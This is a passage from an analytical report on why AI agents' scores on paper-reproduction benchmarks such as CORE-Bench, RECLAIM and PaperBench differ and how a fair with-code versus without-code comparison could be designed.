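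The scaffold can affect scores even more than the limits do. GPT-5.4's score on v1.1 differed by about 44 points between two scaffolds, a larger gap than the one between many scores that people might want to compare.

### CORE-Bench v1.1 and RECLAIM's Run tier

Even two scores for rerunning code may not be comparable. In 2026, the best agents scored between 97.4% and 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1, while the best agent scored 41% in RECLAIM's Run tier, where authors released their code, data and trained weights.

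The published data rule out some explanations, limit others, and leave several open.

| Possible explanation | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Chance | Ruled out. The 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 58% for the 41%, and 91% to 100% for the perfect score. |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Ruled out. A CORE-Bench task can have several questions and a RECLAIM task has one target, so this should make CORE-Bench scores lower. |
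| Too little GPU time | Very unlikely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent with the 41%, used 26% of its total budget. |
| ARM processors | A small part. They account for five of MiniMax-M2.7's failures, and without those it would still have scored at most 24%. |
| Mistakes by the auditor | Part of the gap at most. |
| Published numbers that the code doesn't produce | Probably part of the gap. |
| Weaker models or scaffold | Unknown. |
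| Less tidy code, or settings the agent must find itself | Unknown. |
| More leaked answers in CORE-Bench | Unknown. |

Given the auditor's F1 score, people judging the same attempts would have passed at most 105 runs, which is 32 more than the auditor passed. Even if all 32 were in the Run tier, the four agents' combined success rate there would rise only from 23% to 46%.

RECLAIM's targets, unlike CORE-Bench's, are the numbers published in the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the released files were available, but not that the code produces those numbers. In 24 of the 136 Run-tier attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Counting all 24 as successes would raise the combined success rate to 40%.

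That isn't a strict upper limit, because a faulty release can cause other kinds of failure. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the paper, so an agent that trusts the file may evaluate the wrong model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of the 34 papers, so if the auditor was right about those, at least 14 can be reproduced, and the highest possible score in the Run tier is between 41% and 100%.

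The randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the choice of papers and targets matters. It wasn't limited to papers known to reproduce, and the success rate of its GPT-5.4 sessions was about 25 percentage points lower than the same agent's on CORE-Bench v1.1. If the same drop applied to RECLAIM, it would explain less than half of the gap.

Differences between the agents probably explain much of the remaining difference in scores. Success rates in the Run tier ranged from 9% to 41% depending on the model, and RECLAIM's results don't include Claude, GPT or Gemini. Salunkhe and colleagues chose a simple scaffold so that no model would benefit from software tuned for it, which may have lowered all four models' scores.

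Two experiments would largely settle whether the gap in scores comes mainly from the agents or from the papers and targets. One would run GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on RECLAIM's 34 Run papers, and the other would run DeepSeek-V4-Flash in RECLAIM's scaffold on CORE-Bench v1.1. If GPT-5.4 scored close to 100% on the Run papers, the agents would explain most of the gap, whereas a score around 50% would mean the papers and targets matter more.

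### Common scales and rankings

It is hard to correct for these differences by putting the scores on a common scale. One option is to turn partial credit into a count of papers reproduced. If a PaperBench paper counted only when the agent met every requirement, every agent tested in 2025 would score zero, and the original authors might too. A lower pass mark avoids that, but the choice of mark is arbitrary and has a large effect. On PaperBenchX, the top score is 14% with a pass mark of 90% and 59.1% with partial credit.

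Dividing each score by a human score doesn't make them comparable either. On PaperBench, o1's 26.6% is about 64% of the human score of 41.4%. On CORE-Bench, the human level is 100% because the benchmark includes only papers whose code people had already run. An agent that scored 64% on CORE-Bench would then seem equal to o1, even though it had fully reproduced most of its tasks and o1 had matched almost no results. The human score on PaperBench also depends on giving people 48 hours and keeping the best of three attempts.

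Comparing how agents rank on the two kinds of task is more promising than comparing their scores. If the same agents did both, their rankings might show whether the tasks measure the same ability. A few models have done both, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 rank in opposite orders. GPT-4o scored 21.5% on the original CORE-Bench and 4.1% on PaperBench, while DeepSeek R1 scored 6.7% and 6.0%. That could mean that R1 is relatively better at writing code from a paper, but the two CORE-Bench runs were about a year apart and may not have used the same version of the scaffold.

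Changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models even within a single benchmark. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, GPT-5.4 came last of three models on CORE-Bench v1.1, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. With each model in its developer's own scaffold and GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 came first, though only by one task. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 in one scaffold and lost to it in the other. So a different order on another benchmark doesn't show that the tasks need different abilities.

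RECLAIM avoids most of these problems by using the same four agents, scaffold and auditor throughout. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 were the top two agents both when given all the authors' files and when given no code. This is some evidence that agents that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at the other. But a ranking can't show how much the code helps, because the order would be the same whether every agent lost 5 or 50 percentage points without it.

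### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would give the same agents the same papers twice, once with the authors' code and once without, and keep the targets and scoring the same. A separate study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, came close to this when its two agents worked on one 2014 sociology article with and without the original authors' code. A benchmark would need many more papers and some additional precautions:

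- People should first run the authors' code and confirm that it produces the target. The highest possible score with the code is then 100%.
- The paper should be available in both conditions, with its results either visible in both or hidden in both. Otherwise the agent could copy numbers in only one of them.
- Only the final result should count towards the main score, because marks for writing code would reward the agent for the authors' work. Someone should still check that the agent used the paper's method.
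- The authors' code should be too new to be in the models' training data. One way to arrange this is to get it from the authors before they publish it.
- Each agent should have enough time to write the program from scratch, and the evaluators should record when it finishes. A short limit would measure speed as much as ability.
- Each agent should attempt every paper several times, since results vary a lot between runs.

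Suppose an agent attempts 40 papers under these conditions, with these (invented) results:

| | Reproduced without code | Not reproduced without code |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced with code | 10 | 14 |
| Not reproduced with code | 2 | 14 |

The agent reproduces 24 papers with the code (60%) and 12 without it (30%). The 24 papers with the same outcome in both conditions cancel out, so the difference depends only on the other 16:

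$$\frac{14-2}{40} = 30 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is about 13 to 47 points, so even 40 papers would give only a rough estimate. Two separate groups of 40 papers with the same rates would give a slightly wider interval, about 9 to 51. The main advantage of using the same papers twice is that a difference in difficulty between two sets of papers can't be mistaken for the effect of missing code.

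Much of what such an experiment needs already exists. RECLAIM has 67 papers with released code, each with a fixed target and GPU budget, and Salunkhe and colleagues have published their software. Their runs cost $12.21 on average, so having the same four agents attempt all 67 papers without the code would cost about $3,300 at that price, though writing programs from scratch may well cost more. The evaluators would have to block access to the original repositories, and people would first have to reproduce the targets, which would probably take more effort than the rest of the experiment.
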